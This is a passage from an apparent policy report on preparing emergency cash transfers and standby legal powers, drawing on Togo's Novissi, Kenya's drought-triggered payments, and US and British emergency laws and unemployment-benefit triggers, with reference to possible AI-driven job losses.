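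Togo, often cited as a counterexample to the idea that governments must prepare, improvised its benefit-specific software during the pandemic but relied on existing data and an existing payment network. The electoral commission had updated the voter roll in late 2019 for an election the following February, and the roll contained 87% of adults, according to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022). If the pandemic had arrived three years after an election, the roll would have been much less accurate. Togo also had more than 15,000 agents who could turn mobile money into cash, and the regional central bank had just relaxed its rules so that telephone companies could open accounts remotely.

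Some people could not use the system. Close to a third of Togolese had no mobile phone, and women were less likely to own one than men. The government let several people register from one phone, which helped those who could borrow one. Most of the six recipients in a focus group had needed help to register and collect the money.

The electoral roll was also useful only for identifying informal workers in a city under lockdown, where the government could assume that nearly all of them had lost income. When Togo extended Novissi to its 100 poorest rural districts, it wanted to pay the poorest people there. Aiken and colleagues calculated that the original occupation rule would have missed 78% of them. Their machine-learning model, which replaced that rule and estimated poverty from phone use, still missed 53%. Paying everyone in selected districts would have missed between 61% and 67%.

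The researchers also found that when the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were actually poor fell by 10% to 14%, which nearly erased the model's advantage over choosing districts. A government that built such a model in advance would have to survey people and retrain it regularly to keep that advantage.

### Kenya registered households before the drought

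Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme (HSNP) works in dry northern counties, originally Mandera, Marsabit, Turkana and Wajir. In its second phase, from 2013 to 2018, it gave 100,000 poor households 2,700 shillings (about $27) a month, according to an evaluation by Oxford Policy Management, a consultancy. It also registered the other households in the four counties so that it could pay them in a drought.

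Registration covered 374,806 households, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Shock-responsive social protection in practice*. Officials then spent 2014 and 2015 getting bank accounts working. By October 2015, 82% of the regular households and 76% of the emergency ones had active accounts. This result is useful for planning standby capacity because even an intensive effort left about a quarter of emergency households without a working account.

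The trigger is the Vegetation Condition Index, which compares how green an area looks from a satellite with the greenest and barest readings on record for the same time of year. Hassan gives the bands in a presentation on the programme.

| Drought category | Index value |
|---|---|
| Extreme | Below 15 |
| Very severe | 15 to 20 |
| Severe | 21 to 29 |
| Moderate | 30 to 39 |
| None | 40 to 59 |
| Wet | 60 or more |

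Payments to additional households start when the index for a sub-county reaches the severe band. The original design added 25% of households at that point and raised coverage to 75% in an extreme drought, choosing the poorest first from a ranking made at registration. Each household received one month's transfer for each month of drought. Hassan calls this a "no-regrets" approach, in which money is sent based on the satellite reading, before anyone has confirmed that people are hungry.

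The first emergency rounds took place in April and May 2015, under a design that allowed for up to 272,000 extra households, according to the *Drought Emergency Scale-up Payments Process Review*. A longer drought followed, and *Evaluation of the Kenya Hunger Safety Net Programme Phase 2* (Farhat, Merttens and Riungu, 2017) reports 381,132 emergency payments to 97,922 households between November 2016 and May 2017, or about four each.

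Oduor, presenting the programme for Kenya's drought authority, said it had paid people "within a few weeks of the trigger". This is the operating agency's own account, and it measures the delay from when the index crossed the threshold. Farhat and colleagues found that recipients tended to regard the payments as timely, but their impressions are a weak substitute for a record of payment dates.

There is less evidence that the emergency payments helped people than that they reached them. In monitoring surveys presented by Fitzgibbon, 86% of emergency recipients said they had spent money on food. Nearly half had bought water, compared with about a third of regular recipients, as one would expect in a drought. But Fitzgibbon also listed as open questions what impact the payments had, whether people accepted the satellite index as a trigger, and how long emergency payments should last. By then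 the programme had already spent years registering households and opening accounts.

Kenya's standby system was also poorly suited to the pandemic, because a satellite index cannot detect a lockdown and the register covered only part of the country. Britain funded a separate Covid-19 transfer under HSNP, with payments starting in October 2020, six months after Togo's. Oxford Policy Management's *Evaluation of FCDO's COVID-19 Cash Transfer in Kenya* (2021) stressed the need to prepare in advance for using social protection in a shock. Years of preparing for drought did not produce a fast payment for this shock, though Kenya's response that year also included other schemes.

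The programme has since grown. Its third phase, which began in 2019, aims to pay 133,000 households regularly and up to 750,000 more in emergencies, according to *Hunger Safety Net Programme (HSNP Phase 3)*, the project page of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO). Emergency payments have reached up to 679,120 additional beneficiaries, Oxford Policy Management (2025) reports. Kenya has also taken over management and financing from its donors.

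The benefit has not kept pace with prices. During the drought of early 2026, the government released 778.5m shillings for 133,101 registered households, according to Radio Generation's *Gov't disburses Sh778 million to shield vulnerable households amid drought*. The sum covered the December and January payments for all of them and February's for one county. That works out at exactly 2,700 shillings per payment, the same as in the phase that ended in 2018. A standby benefit fixed in cash loses value as prices rise unless someone is responsible for updating it.

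### Reserves and yearly plans

Governments also need money for transfers to the people they register, so Kenya keeps a National Drought Emergency Fund and, according to Hassan, reserves 25% of its drought-response money for extending HSNP. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme, which supports poor rural families, usually in return for public work, has its own contingency budget. In the early 2010s this equalled 20% of the basic budget, and districts held a quarter of it while regions held the rest. Local officials could add households or extend payments after a bad harvest without waiting for an international appeal.

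Before the pandemic, Sierra Leone had a small cash programme for 12,000 households. After Ebola and the 2017 floods in the capital, it arranged external emergency finance in advance, as Gentilini describes. Its 2019 reform included a $4m contingency budget, which the government activated in 2020, allowing it to pay people sooner. Planners had designed the arrangement with floods and epidemics in mind, but it was flexible enough to cover a lockdown. The money was general-purpose, whereas Kenya's scheme relied on a satellite trigger, and this probably explains much of the difference in how well the two suited the pandemic.

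The United States prepares disaster food aid mainly through written plans. The Disaster Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program gives grocery benefits, usually for one month, to households that would not ordinarily qualify for food stamps. A state can ask to open the program once the president has declared a disaster that makes individuals eligible for federal aid, and federal officials must approve the request. Every state has to file an updated plan each year that covers areas such as application sites, staffing and fraud checks.

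Filing a plan takes little work and makes someone reread the rules every year, which might have exposed the problems with Disaster Unemployment Assistance before 2020. However, filing does not test whether the plan would work. Food aid plans have the advantage of relying on a system in constant use, since states load ordinary grocery benefits onto payment cards every month. New Zealand's pandemic subsidy similarly relied on software that its benefits ministry had already used after two earthquakes.

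### Paying before the flood

In July 2020 the UN World Food Programme sent about $53 each to households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before the flood reached its peak. It used flood forecasts to decide when to act and mobile money to pay. Brookings' *Accelerating digital cash transfers to the world's poorest* reports that in the last major floods, in 2017 and 2019, support arrived about 100 days after the peak. Some of its writers run or fund such programmes.

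A study by Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst covers a cash transfer to roughly 23,000 households. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and about three months later they were still eating better than the comparison group. They also had better food security for their children, were more likely to evacuate and took on less debt.

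These are large effects for $53, but the study does not isolate the effect of paying early. It was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers identified comparable households after the event instead of assigning transfers at random beforehand. The comparison households received no transfer from the programme, so the results combine the effect of getting $53 with the effect of getting it early. To separate the two, a trial would have to give every household the same sum and choose at random which received it before the flood and which three months later.

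The case for standby capacity depends on the effect of paying early rather than the effect of paying at all, because a slow programme also pays eventually. The evacuation result is the best evidence that timing mattered in Bangladesh, since a household cannot use money that arrives in October to move its family and animals in July. The effect on debt is weaker evidence, because early payment can reduce borrowing while families wait, but a transfer at any time would also reduce it.

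The closest evidence on delayed payments to unemployed people is the bank data from 2020, which showed that spending fell by a fifth among Americans whose benefits were badly delayed. A laid-off office worker usually has some savings and can borrow at lower rates than a farmer on a river island. Early payment would therefore probably protect office workers less per dollar than it protected Bangladeshi households, although it could protect workers without savings nearly as much.

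### From floods to layoffs

Flood and drought triggers are comparatively easy to calibrate. Floods and droughts return every few years, and satellites and river gauges have recorded many of them, so Kenya can count how often a threshold of 30 would have released money and how often people were in need at the time. There is no comparable record of mass job loss caused by AI. A government could test a threshold on past recessions, but there have been few of them, and most of the jobs lost in them had nothing to do with AI.

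Location also identifies the victims of weather disasters. A flood affects everyone on a flooded island, and Novissi similarly assumed that every informal worker in a locked-down city had lost income. AI may eliminate one job in an office and make the person at the next desk more productive, so location would be a poor guide to who has lost income. A programme that paid by occupation would need exposure scores, which change too much from one AI model to another for deciding who receives money.

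Mistaken payments are also less wasteful in disaster relief. If a flood forecast is wrong, $53 has still gone to a poor family that can use it, which is why "no-regrets" payments make sense there. A month's salary sent to a programmer who keeps the job does far less good, so a wage-replacement scheme has to wait until the job has ended. A smaller payment could still go out early, such as a flat sum to recent claimants whose ordinary benefits are about to expire when hiring collapses.

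Disaster relief also has a clearer end than support after lasting job losses would. A flood recedes within weeks, and Kenya's index is updated every month, so a new reading can end the payments. Even so, Fitzgibbon listed the length of emergency payments among the programme's unsolved problems. After lasting job losses, no index would return to normal, so the government would need another reason to stop paying.

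The practical work of delivering payments applies to AI shocks much better than the triggers do. Peru's three-month gap and Kenya's inactive accounts both involve steps that any payment must go through, whatever caused the loss of income. Togo's use of an electoral roll is relevant to young people who are never hired because of AI, since they appear on voter lists before payrolls. The roll cannot show who would have had a job, but a government could use it to get the names of people to invite and to check their identities.

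## The record of standby legal powers

Governments need legal authority to make payments, even when they already have a register and a payment system. By July 2020, American states were adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Congress then let the supplement lapse and the payments stopped, although the states still had the software, the staff and the claimants.

A standby power is authority to act that is granted before it is needed. The law that creates it has to settle who may use it, on what condition, with what money, for how long, and who can end it. The law has to cover money separately because permission to act rarely includes permission to spend. The US Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out anything Congress has not appropriated, so a president with wide emergency powers and no appropriation can only redirect funds that Congress voted for something else. In Britain,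 ministers who need cash before Parliament has voted it must draw on a Contingencies Fund, whose size Parliament limits by law.

### Britain's tax regulator

In his April 1961 budget speech (Hansard 1961), the chancellor, Selwyn Lloyd, asked for a power to change taxes between budgets, so that he could stimulate or restrain spending at any time of year. The Treasury could raise or lower most taxes on goods, including those on alcohol, tobacco and petrol, by up to 10% of the existing charge, but it had to use the same percentage for every tax. The Commons had to approve each order, and all orders would expire on 31 August 1962 unless Parliament renewed the power. The taxes raised about £2,300m a year, so the Treasury could put a little over £200m a year into the economy or take that much out.

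Lloyd stressed that the power required no new administrative system. Traders already paid these taxes, and a surcharge only changed the amount. He also asked for a payroll surcharge of up to four shillings a week per employee, and proposed to collect it through the National Insurance stamp that employers already bought. He admitted that this could confuse people about what the stamp paid for, but no other way of collecting the surcharge was ready.

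The opposition attacked the condition for using the power, which allowed the Treasury to act if it thought this expedient for "regulating the balance between demand and resources". Labour's Douglas Jay feared that a chancellor facing a trade deficit would use the power to raise taxes at the expense of jobs. In the June debate (Hansard, 1961), he asked whether an economy with 10%, 20% or 30% of its workers unemployed might count as balanced, and proposed adding a reference to full employment. Anthony Barber, for the government, replied that the clause already did not give the Treasury a free hand.

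Lloyd first used the power about three months after requesting it, to raise taxes during a sterling crisis. Hansard (1961) records him announcing the full 10% surcharge on 25 July, effective at midnight. It withdrew £210m a year from the economy. The surcharge took effect within hours, faster than any payment programme described so far, because it changed a rate in a system that was already running.

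Lloyd expanded the power in his April 1962 budget. He ended the surcharge but reset the ordinary tax rates to raise about as much as before, and asked for a new power to add another 10% (Hansard, 1962). The MP Mitchison complained, also in Hansard, that the chancellor was making the increase permanent while remaining free to impose a second. A duty of £100 in early 1961 could thus have reached £121 by the summer of 1962. Parliament approved each of these changes. Lloyd let the payroll surcharge lapse unused, remarking on the horror it had aroused.

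The other limits were also loosened. By 1963 the chancellor was complaining that the deadline of 21 calendar days for a Commons vote made the power unusable for most of the summer recess. His solution, for tax cuts only, was to count just the days when Parliament sat (Hansard, 1963). The requirement to treat all taxes alike ended the following year, when the Treasury gained the right to exempt one or more of five groups of taxes. The chancellor spoke of the "erosion of parliamentary control" he was proposing and said he had expected more opposition (Hansard, 1964).

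A similar power over value added tax (VAT) worked well in the financial crisis. HM Treasury's *The Value Added Tax (Change of Rate) Order 2008* (2008) cut the rate from 17.5% to 15% with a week's notice. HM Revenue and Customs' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Value Added Tax (Change of Rate) Order 2008* (2008) estimates that the cut would put £3.8bn into the economy by April 2009 and £8.6bn over the following year. The government's enforcement costs were negligible. The memorandum estimates that changing prices and software would cost businesses £175m for the cut and £125m for the return to the old rate. The power allows changes of up to a quarter of the rate for one year. Ministers wanted the cut to last 13 months, so they needed ordinary legislation for the final month.

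### Congress refuses Kennedy

President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for two standby powers in 1962. In his February *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1962), he requested $2bn for public works in a future recession. He argued that programmes that wait for the normal legislative process may come too late to justify their cost. In May, he sent a second letter with the same title (Kennedy, 1962), requesting authority to cut income tax rates by up to five percentage points.

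| | Britain's regulator | Kennedy's tax cut | Kennedy's public works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Treasury | President | President |
| Condition | Treasury thinks it expedient for balancing demand and resources | Economic circumstances require it | Unemployment rises by a set amount, and the president finds the programme necessary |
| Limit | 10% of each tax | Five points, worth $10bn a year | $2bn |
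| Duration | August 1962, unless renewed | Six months, with one extension | Projects that can finish within 12 months |
| Legislature's check | Commons must approve each order | Congress can block it within 31 days | Congress writes the formula beforehand |
| Outcome | Granted and used in 1961 | Never likely to pass | Congress voted for immediate spending instead |

Kennedy requested two standby powers that were in some ways more tightly limited than Lloyd's, but Congress granted him neither. *Kennedy's Keynesian Budgetary Politics and the 1962 Public Works Acceleration Act* (Jacobs and Savage, 2018) describes strong resistance from members of Congress who wanted to keep control of where and when the government spent money. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, argued that Congress could act quickly enough if a depression threatened. The Senate passed a version with the standby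 authority by 44 votes to 32, but House leaders were already planning to shrink or drop the authority. The final act provided $900m for immediate works, compared with the $2.5bn the administration had by then requested.

Events supported Kennedy's point about timing. The recession ended in early 1961, but the act did not become law until September 1962, and according to Jacobs and Savage the government was still spending the money in 1970. However, public works are slow to build, and a standby power would not have sped up construction.

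British ministers come from the majority in the Commons and can usually count on its votes. An American president often faces a Congress that regards spending as its own responsibility and may be controlled by the other party. A standby power would therefore save more time in the American system, but it is also harder to obtain there.

### A bank rescue with a plan and no power

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo on what to do if the crisis got worse. Staff called it the "break the glass" plan. Swagel (2009) recounts that it had gone through more than a dozen versions by the end of April. The options were to buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. The memo proposed a fund of $500bn, twice the mortgage losses that analysts then expected.

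The Treasury did not ask Congress for the money. Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would approve such a fund while the economy was growing, or approve one that the Treasury would not spend at once. Jester, Nason and Norton, who like Swagel had served on the Treasury team, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that a refusal might have set off the collapse the team was trying to prevent.

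The Treasury therefore did not take the plan to Congress until 18 September, three days after Lehman Brothers failed, when it asked for $700bn. The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day, a loss of more than $1 trillion. The House approved it on 3 October.

The Treasury's favoured option, buying the bad mortgage assets, then proved too slow. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and advisers told the Treasury that it could not hold even a trial auction, for a few hundred million dollars, until about December. Officials instead designed a programme to buy bank shares and presented it to the banks on 13 October, ten days after the vote. They could switch only because they had pressed for broad wording, which covered any financial instrument whose purchase the Treasury thought necessary for stability. A law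 limited to the Treasury's first request, which covered only mortgage-related assets, would not have allowed the share purchases.

Congress kept control by releasing only $350bn at first and requiring a second vote for the rest. The Treasury therefore limited the bank programme to $250bn and kept some funds in reserve for unexpected needs.

On 13 July 2008, the Treasury requested a standby power over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, hoping that a large enough power would reassure investors and never be needed. Congress granted it on 30 July. Share prices kept falling, the companies turned out to be insolvent, and the government took them over on 7 September. According to Swagel, nobody had considered using the power so soon.

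In calm times, it should be easier to ask a legislature for a standing benefit for displaced workers than for a bank rescue. Depositors and lenders run because they expect others to, so a public request for rescue money can start a run. Preparing for layoffs does not cause employers to lay people off, although they may be slightly more willing to do so if they know a benefit is ready.

### The Federal Reserve reopens its programmes

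The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not need a vote in Congress to make emergency loans in 2008. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act has allowed such lending in "unusual and exigent circumstances" since the 1930s, and the Federal Reserve can create the money it lends. It devised its programmes one at a time that year. It began lending to securities dealers in March, to buyers of money market funds' assets in September and to companies issuing short-term debt in October. In November it announced a programme for consumer and business loans.

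Between 17 and 23 March 2020, the Fed announced versions of all four 2008 programmes. It saved time mostly on design, since officials could start from old terms, contracts and legal opinions. The programmes did not always open faster once announced. The Fed started buying companies' short-term debt 20 days after the announcement in 2008 and 28 days after it in 2020. The dealer programme opened after one day in 2008 and three days in 2020. The wait for the consumer and business programme fell from about 16 weeks to 12.

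Congress had also narrowed section 13(3) in 2010, requiring the Treasury secretary's approval and barring programmes designed to rescue a single firm. Neither limit stopped the Fed from acting within a week. The comparison overstates the case for standby powers in one respect, because the Fed lends money and expects repayment, while a benefits agency needs an appropriation.

### Britain's emergency act of 2020

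After a pandemic exercise in 2016, British officials drafted an influenza bill, which they drew on for the Coronavirus Act when Covid-19 arrived. The coronavirus bill reached Parliament on 19 March 2020 and became law on 25 March. The earlier draft was useful for matters such as registering deaths and bringing retired nurses back to work, but it offered little on wages.

The furlough scheme relied on a short section of one act, which let the Treasury direct the tax authority, HMRC, to take on new functions related to coronavirus. A separate act raised the limit on the Contingencies Fund from 2% to 50% of the previous year's authorised spending, so that departments had cash before Parliament voted their budgets. Together they gave ministers legal authority and funding within a week of the scheme's announcement.

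They did not give HMRC the right to recover overpayments. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC took a calculated risk that Parliament would grant it later, which Parliament did in the Finance Act that July. The risk was modest for a government with a large majority. It would be much greater in a divided legislature, where opponents could delay the recovery clause or demand concessions in return for passing it. A draft law prepared in advance can include a recovery clause with almost no extra work.

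### Disaster money for unemployed Americans

On 8 August 2020, while negotiations in Congress were stalled, President Trump ordered the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay a new wage top-up from its disaster fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Lost Wages Assistance* (2022) traces the authority to the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, which lets FEMA help people with "other needs" after a disaster. The order allowed up to $44bn. FEMA would pay $300 a week, and the states would add $100, the 25% share that the law requires.

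FEMA committed its first grant within 11 days. It could not reach the unemployed itself, so it sent the money through the states' unemployment systems. The terms of the old law caused problems immediately. States had no budget for their $100 share, so the administration let them count benefits they were already paying toward it. People receiving less than $100 a week in benefits did not qualify. Claimants also had to certify that they had lost work because of the pandemic, and one state could not record this for its regular claimants. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, that state made $341m of payments without the certification.

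Thirty-four states had not started paying Lost Wages Assistance when FEMA warned in September that the fund was exhausted, according to the Augusta Free Press' *States exhausting $300 LWA payments*. In CBS News' *Trump's $300 in weekly unemployment benefits extended to 6 weeks*, a fellow of The Century Foundation counted 17 states that had started. Evermore reports that fewer than half of states were running the programme when funding ended on 5 September. The American Action Forum's *The State of the Lost Wages Assistance Program* (2020) attributes the delay to outdated state systems.

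The programme did better than those September counts suggest. EY's *Most states are paying the added weekly unemployment benefit* (2020) shows that most states were paying by 22 September. Every state except South Dakota eventually took part, and together they paid $36.5bn, but much of it was for weeks that had already passed.

Haste also cost money. *FEMA Did Not Implement Controls to Prevent More than $3.7 Billion* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, examined 21 state agencies that had paid out about $30bn. It classed $3.7bn, or roughly 12%, as improper, including $3.3bn that was potentially fraudulent. The usual improper payment rate in unemployment insurance was already 11%, so the top-up's errors mostly came from existing faults in that system. The comparison is rough because the two rates were calculated differently.

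The disaster law also made states liable to FEMA for overpayments, even if state law let them forgive the recipient's debt. Congress had to change this in December 2020. The same act revived Congress's own top-up, which had lapsed five months earlier.

That delay is longer than any other in these cases, and the pattern matters for AI.

| Measure | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Introduction | Law | 6 days |
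| US bank rescue, 2008 | Request | Law | 15 days |
| Power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Request | Law | 17 days |
| US tax rebates, 2008 | Proposal | Law | About 6 weeks |
| US unemployment top-up, 2020 | Lapse | Renewal | 5 months |

Legislatures acted within days when a crisis was sudden and undisputed, so Dirksen was right about that kind of emergency. They were slow when the parties disagreed about whether the emergency was over and whether benefits discouraged work. A gradual loss of office jobs, with economists arguing over the cause, would look much more like the second half of 2020 than March. A standby power could then save months, but any decision to use it would face the same disagreement.

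### How emergency powers outgrow their purpose

Opponents of standby powers have good evidence from the United States. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to rein in open-ended emergencies. Under the act, an emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year, and Congress must consider ending it every six months. Yearly renewal restrains little because the president both holds the powers and decides whether to renew the emergency. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

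Legislatures can lose control of spending as well. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375bn for barriers on the Mexican border, less than the $5.7bn he wanted. He declared an emergency and used it to move $3.6bn from military construction projects to the barriers. Both houses voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions.

The tariffs of 2025 show how broadly a president can use a loosely worded power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports. Earlier presidents had used it mainly for sanctions, but Trump used it to tax goods from most of the world, citing drug smuggling and trade deficits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. By then importers had paid more than $100bn in these tariffs.

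The ruling shows that courts can stop the misuse of a power, but may do so only long after it begins. An unlawful tariff leaves the government owing refunds to companies that kept their customs records. If a court struck down an emergency benefit after a year, the government would have to recover money that millions of unemployed people had already spent, or find a legal way to forgive the debt. A benefits agency therefore has a strong reason to want explicit legal authority, even when an older law might cover the payments.

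### Which limits hold

An expiry date works best when it ends the power unless the legislature acts. Britain's regulator, a standby power to change indirect tax rates, lapsed each year unless Parliament renewed it. This forced the chancellor to defend it in public, but Parliament kept renewing it and the power grew. The Coronavirus Act set a two-year limit on most of its emergency provisions and provided for a Commons vote every six months. That vote covered all the temporary provisions together, so an MP could not reject one without rejecting the rest.

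The default outcome also matters for approval votes. Kennedy's tax cut would have taken effect unless both houses passed a resolution against it, which would not have needed the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress cannot overturn executive action this way. A resolution now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, as the 2019 votes confirmed. An American standby power therefore has to expire after a fixed period unless Congress votes to continue it. For example, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Trump turned to after the 2026 ruling, allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, and only Congress can extend them.

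The legislature must also be able to vote when the shock comes. A 21-day deadline for the vote nearly prevented Britain from using its regulator in the summer. A legislature could let payments start during a recess and vote when it returns, as Kennedy proposed for his tax cut.

A spending cap protects the legislature's authority over money, but planners have to set it according to how fast the money will be paid out. The 2020 top-up cost about $6bn a week. At that rate, a 13-week programme would have needed nearly $80bn, and the $44bn ceiling would have run out in the eighth week. Releasing half the money and voting on the rest, as Congress did with the bank rescue, allows a quick start without handing over the whole sum at once.

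The condition for use is the hardest part to draft, because a narrow condition makes the power less likely to fit the shock that occurs. The clause on "the balance between demand and resources" barely restrained the Treasury, but the bank rescue succeeded under a clause almost as loose. One solution is to set a tight condition for when the power may start and looser terms for what it may pay for, up to a cap. Kennedy's public works bill came close to this. It required both a rise in unemployment and a finding by the president, although it also listed the permitted spending in detail.

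Requiring officials to show that AI caused the job losses would repeat the trouble states had in 2020 with certifying Covid-19 as the reason for each claim. The condition could instead be lost jobs or reduced hiring from any cause, so the same power would also cover an ordinary recession.

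## Statistics and the decision to switch on

A law that ties emergency payments to job losses needs a statistic, a threshold, and a rule for ending the payments. Benefit claims, household surveys and payroll records count different people and become available with different delays, so the choice of statistic determines in advance which shocks the government will respond to.

### False alarms and misses

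A trigger can fire when there is no shock, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire during a real one, which is a miss. Firing a year late is a partial miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires a better statistic.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If F is the money wasted by a month of unnecessary payments, and M is the harm done by a month's delay in a real shock, a government that wants the best average result should switch on payments once the probability that the shock is real exceeds F / (F + M).

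In the earlier worked example, a month of unneeded payments wasted a fifth of $10bn, so F is $2bn. If M is also $2bn, the government should act once the probability of a shock reaches 50%. If M is $0.5bn, the more cautious estimate, it should wait until the probability reaches 80%. If the programme only lengthens unemployment benefits, a false alarm might waste $0.2bn a month, because few people use up their ordinary benefits in a healthy job market. With M still at $0.5bn, the government should then act at 29%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a payment to everyone needs much stronger evidence than a benefit that only unemployed people can claim.

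False alarms may also lead people to search less hard for work, because their benefits last longer. State unemployment rates are estimates that statisticians later revise, so some states have extended benefits because of a figure that turned out to be wrong. *The limited macroeconomic effects of unemployment benefit extensions*, by Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis, used these errors to isolate the effect of the extra weeks and found that it was small. Their later work with John Coglianese ruled out an effect on the unemployment rate of more than 0.04 percentage points for each extra month of benefits.

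Most of those extensions, however, lengthened benefits that were already long. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, which covers five decades, finds that extensions have substantial effects on unemployment when benefits are short but minimal effects when they are already long, as in the Great Recession of 2007–09. Benefits are now short, at 26 weeks or fewer in nearly every state, so an extension triggered by a false alarm in late 2026 could raise unemployment more than the earlier estimates imply.

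### Extended Benefits, an automatic trigger from 1970

The United States has had an automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. Under the Extended Benefits programme, workers who use up their regular benefits can claim more weeks if unemployment in their state is high enough. The state and the federal government each pay half.

The original rule used the insured unemployment rate, the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of jobs covered by unemployment insurance (UI). According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials on Unemployment Compensation* (1974), a state qualified when this rate averaged at least 4% over 13 weeks and was at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. The second test, a look-back, limits the extra weeks to states where unemployment has risen, so a state with steadily high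 unemployment does not qualify.

Congress has since raised the 4% level and let states adopt easier triggers. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019) sets out the formulas.

| Statistic | Level | Look-back | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate (mandatory) | 5% | 120% of the average for the same period in the last two years | 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | 6% | None | 13 |
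| Total unemployment rate (optional) | 6.5% | 110% of the lower figure for the same period in the last two years | 13 |
| Total unemployment rate (optional) | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | 20 |

The total rate is the usual unemployment rate, which counts everyone who is out of work and looking, with or without benefits. The programme averages it over three months. A state that switches on or off must stay that way for at least 13 weeks.

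Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese conclude that Extended Benefits has played almost no role in supporting the economy early in recessions. One reason is that the trigger levels are too high. The national insured unemployment rate peaked at 3.3% in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0% in the 2001 recession, so few states came near the 5% trigger. That level has also become harder to reach as a smaller share of unemployed people claim benefits.

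The share of short-term unemployed people who collected regular benefits in 2018 ranged from 10.8% in North Carolina to 63.4% in New Jersey. At those rates, an insured unemployment rate of 5% would require short-term unemployment of about 8% in New Jersey and more than 40% in North Carolina. The real gap is smaller because more people claim benefits when layoffs rise. Even so, the mandatory trigger is hardest to meet in the states where the smallest share of unemployed people collect benefits.

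The second reason is cost. States that adopt the optional triggers have to pay half of the extra benefits. No more than 11 states had ever adopted the triggers based on total unemployment, except from 2009 to 2013, when the federal government paid the full cost.

The look-back can end extra benefits while unemployment is still high. If a state's unemployment rate jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there, the state qualifies under the 6.5% trigger for two years, because at least one of the earlier figures is still 5%. In the third year both earlier figures are 9%, so the state needs 9.9% to keep qualifying, and the extra benefits stop. After the Great Recession, Congress temporarily extended the look-back to three years. The problem with the look-back would be worse after lasting job losses from AI, because the rule treats persistently high unemployment as normal.

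In late 2026 the mandatory trigger is far from being met. The insured unemployment rate was 1.2% in early April, when about 1.9 million people were claiming benefits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). At that ratio, a 5% rate would mean about 8 million claimants. CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* reports that no state has Extended Benefits switched on. It also explains that the usual extension is half of a state's regular weeks, up to a maximum of 13. Florida offers 12 regular weeks, so its extension would be six.

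### Emergency extensions by Congress

Congress has repeatedly intervened when the trigger fell short. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* counts nine temporary expansions. A table in the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials on the Emergency Unemployment Compensation Act of 1974* (1977) shows that by early 1977 a worker could claim emergency benefits, in addition to regular and extended benefits, up to the 65th week of unemployment. After the Great Recession, the maximum reached a record 99 weeks.

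These extensions were often late. The emergency programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after the recessions had ended. In 2008, though, Congress acted sooner than an automatic rule might have. Its first extension began in July, before the national unemployment rate crossed 6.5% in October, ten months into the recession.

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, compared Congress's improvised extensions of unemployment benefits with automatic rules. They simulated the work histories of people in every state and applied 18 trigger designs to the years 2001 to 2015. They judged the timing by the number of vacancies per unemployed person when people received the extra weeks of benefits. At the same total cost, Congress's extensions reached people in weaker job markets than the automatic rules would have.

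This is evidence against the automatic triggers that some economists have recommended for decades, but it is not conclusive. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the number of extra weeks fell from 67 to none. The comparison also covers only downturns that everyone eventually recognised as recessions, and Congress might act more slowly in a disputed one, as it did in late 2020.

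Automatic rules need not cost more than the extensions Congress improvises. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that designs with three or four levels of extra weeks would have cost about as much as Congress spent. However, the Congressional Budget Office compares a new trigger with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions, and this makes an automatic rule look expensive in its estimates.

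Longer benefits also do little at the start of a downturn, whatever triggers them. In a simulated severe recession, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese found that even at the peak, two-thirds of the unemployed had been out of work for less than 26 weeks. They therefore proposed that the same trigger also add $50 to everyone's weekly benefit, which would help people immediately.

In late 2026 unemployment is only 4.0%, but the long-term unemployed already make up 28% of all unemployed people, not far below the one-third in the simulated severe recession. These roughly 1.9 million people have been unemployed for longer than the usual maximum benefit lasts. All four Extended Benefits triggers depend on how many people are unemployed or claiming benefits, not on how long they have been looking for work.

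### A slow rise and a fast one

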